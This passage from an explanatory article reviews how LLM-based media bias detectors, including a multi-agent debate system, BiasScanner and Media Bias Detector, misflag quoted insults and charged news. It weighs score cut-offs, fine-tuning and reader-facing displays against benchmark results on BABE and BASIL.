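Suppose the agents debate *Cole said Reed is a shameless thief*. The bias agent says "biased" with a confidence of 0.8 and cites "shameless thief", so its weight is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. The other two say "neutral" with a confidence of 0.7 and cite nothing, so each has a weight of 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.105. "Biased" gets 0.24 of 0.45, or 53%, and the system flags the sentence. (This leaves out some adjustments that the system makes to the agents' confidence.)

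If the bias agent had cited nothing, its weight would have been zero. But an agent can easily find evidence to cite in a sentence that quotes an insult. The system checks that the cited phrase is in the text, which stops an agent from inventing evidence, but it does not verify who said the phrase.

A final agent, the verifier, can change "biased" to "neutral" but not the reverse. For weaker flags, it asks the model whether the author is biased or is reporting partisan events factually. That question suits Cole's remark, but the verifier skips it when the overall score is at least 0.65 and there is at least one suspect phrase. A harsh enough quotation could therefore stay flagged as biased without going through the only check designed for such cases.

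### More agents, more flags

Joshi and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions on all 4,121 BABE sentences.

| Version | Neutral sentences flagged (of 1,822) | Biased sentences found (of 2,299) | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias agent alone | 136 (7%) | 1,242 (54%) | 1.6 |
| Everything except the debate | 112 (6%) | 1,507 (66%) | 4.5 |
| Full system | 288 (16%) | 1,958 (85%) | 16.5 |

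The full system flags more than twice as many neutral sentences as a single agent, so the debate is a poor remedy for false positives. It may still be worthwhile on BABE, where it also finds 716 more biased sentences. Joshi and colleagues describe its benefit as overwhelmingly one of recall.

The version without the debate is more promising because it wrongly flagged fewer sentences than the single agent and found more of the biased ones. If one sentence in ten were biased, which may be typical of news, about 54% of its flags would be correct, compared with 45% for the single agent and 37% for the full system.

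It isn't clear what produced this improvement, because the version without the debate added two agents, the protected list and the verifier, and Joshi and colleagues didn't test them separately. If most of the improvement came from the protected list, the result would support the charged-words explanation. If most of it came from the verifier, the result would suggest that the model can tell a biased author from a factual report when asked. The model they used is no longer available from the same provider, so they can't rerun the comparison under the original conditions.

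The full system's remaining wrong flags were mainly on political, crime and disaster reports, though the paper doesn't count them by type. Charged subjects therefore seem to cause wrong flags even after several checks. Of the 100 missed sentences that Joshi and colleagues sorted by hand, 46 involved omission, 32 the choice of sources and 22 subtler framing. Requiring quoted evidence can't help much with omissions, because a missing fact leaves no phrase to quote.

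The system did worse on whole articles. On 644 articles from a hyperpartisan news collection, it caught 89% of the hyperpartisan ones, but its precision was only 61% and its accuracy was 75%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about a third of the articles that weren't hyperpartisan.

The full system also used nearly seven times as many tokens as the single agent and cost about two-thirds of a cent per sentence instead of a tenth of a cent. For a reader waiting for a page to load, the delay is probably a bigger problem than the price. When the system processes many sentences at once, however, it finishes one every two seconds on average.

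### Dropping the weakest flags

A simpler remedy is to ignore flags with a low score. In their study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Menzner and Leidner had each model rate the strength of the bias from 0 to 1, and treated flagged sentences that scored below a cut-off as unbiased. As they raised the cut-off, precision rose and recall fell. Up to a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy rose by more than F1 fell, so they considered the filter worthwhile. Beyond that, F1 dropped steeply.

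The filter can't separate correct flags from wrong ones well because their scores are too similar. On average, correct flags scored only 0.115 higher than wrong ones on BABE and 0.072 higher on BASIL. The wrong flags were not all borderline cases, and a cut-off of 0.5 would keep the flags on the wax-worm, Charlottesville and Gallup sentences.

A higher cut-off may suit newspapers better than benchmarks. On the 1,000 test sentences from BABE, raising MABPD's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.5 removed 16 of its 78 wrong flags and lost 9 of its 465 correct ones. If only 100 of 1,000 sentences were biased, the same change in error rates would remove about 33 wrong flags and lose about 2 correct ones. Raising the cut-off again, to 0.6, removed only one more wrong flag on BABE.

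Fine-tuning reduced GPT-3.5's wrong flags on single MBIC sentences much further, but the model also lost much of its recall. A cut-off and fine-tuning can both make a model less likely to flag sentences without improving its ability to tell who is speaking, so their success is little evidence for any of the four explanations.

### What readers see

BiasScanner gives a reason for each flag, which is a useful safeguard because a reader who sees that it flagged a quoted insult can dismiss the flag. The strength score is less useful, because a high score is little evidence that a flag is correct. Of the models that Menzner and Leidner tested, the one behind BiasScanner had the smallest gap between the scores of its correct and wrong flags, at 0.074 on BABE and 0.031 on BASIL.

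On the Chrome Web Store's *Bias Scanner* page, the developers write that the tool is "not necessarily about being the final judge" of bias and that they want to encourage reflection. But a highlight in the middle of an article is a strong visual cue, and few readers will have read that description recently.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) reports that the tool and its web demo flagged 16,229 sentences in 3,710 scans between February 2024 and August 2025, or about four per scan. The count doesn't show how many of the flags were right. The best available estimate of the tool's errors is still its 29% false-positive rate on BABE, which is in English. More than half of the flagged sentences were in German, and the model behind the 2024 release wasn't fine-tuned on German, so its error rate in German could be quite different.

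Other tools change what readers see. The dashboard in *Media Bias Detector* (2025) shows how ten publishers, from the Guardian to Breitbart, cover the same topics, and lets readers draw their own conclusions. GPT-4o labels each article's topic, tone and political lean, people review its output, and the developers publish their prompts. Comparing publishers offers some protection against false positives, because if the model rates every crime report as too negative, the error affects all ten and the differences between them may still be informative. But a publisher that quotes more angry politicians than its rivals could look more slanted than it is.

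Another weakness is that human reviewers judge whether GPT-4o's answer is sound without first labeling the article themselves. The developers chose this method because reasonable people often disagree about such labels, but a reviewer who has just read a plausible answer may accept it too readily.

*NewsUnfold* (Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues) describes a news-reading application that marks biased language and collects readers' feedback. Readers could report wrong flags, and developers could use the reports as training data. But readers' politics would affect what they report. In a 2018 survey cited by Menzner and Leidner, 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned right and 50% of right-wing respondents thought it leaned left. Feedback on a politician's quotation might mainly reflect whether readers like the politician.

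A milder display could also reduce the harm from a wrong flag. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) tests, among other designs, a gauge based on the share of biased words in a passage, leaving out common words such as "is" and "a". The gauge reads low for a share of up to 10%, medium for up to 30%, and high for anything above that. Researchers marked the biased words by hand in the study's passages, which were 40 to 70 words long.

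In a passage of that length, a single quoted insult would usually read as low, which is an improvement on a plain "biased". A gauge applied to single sentences would give higher readings. If "thief" counts as biased, *Councillor Reed is a thief* has one biased word out of three and reads as high. Adding "Cole said" lowers the reading to medium, but only because it makes the sentence two words longer.
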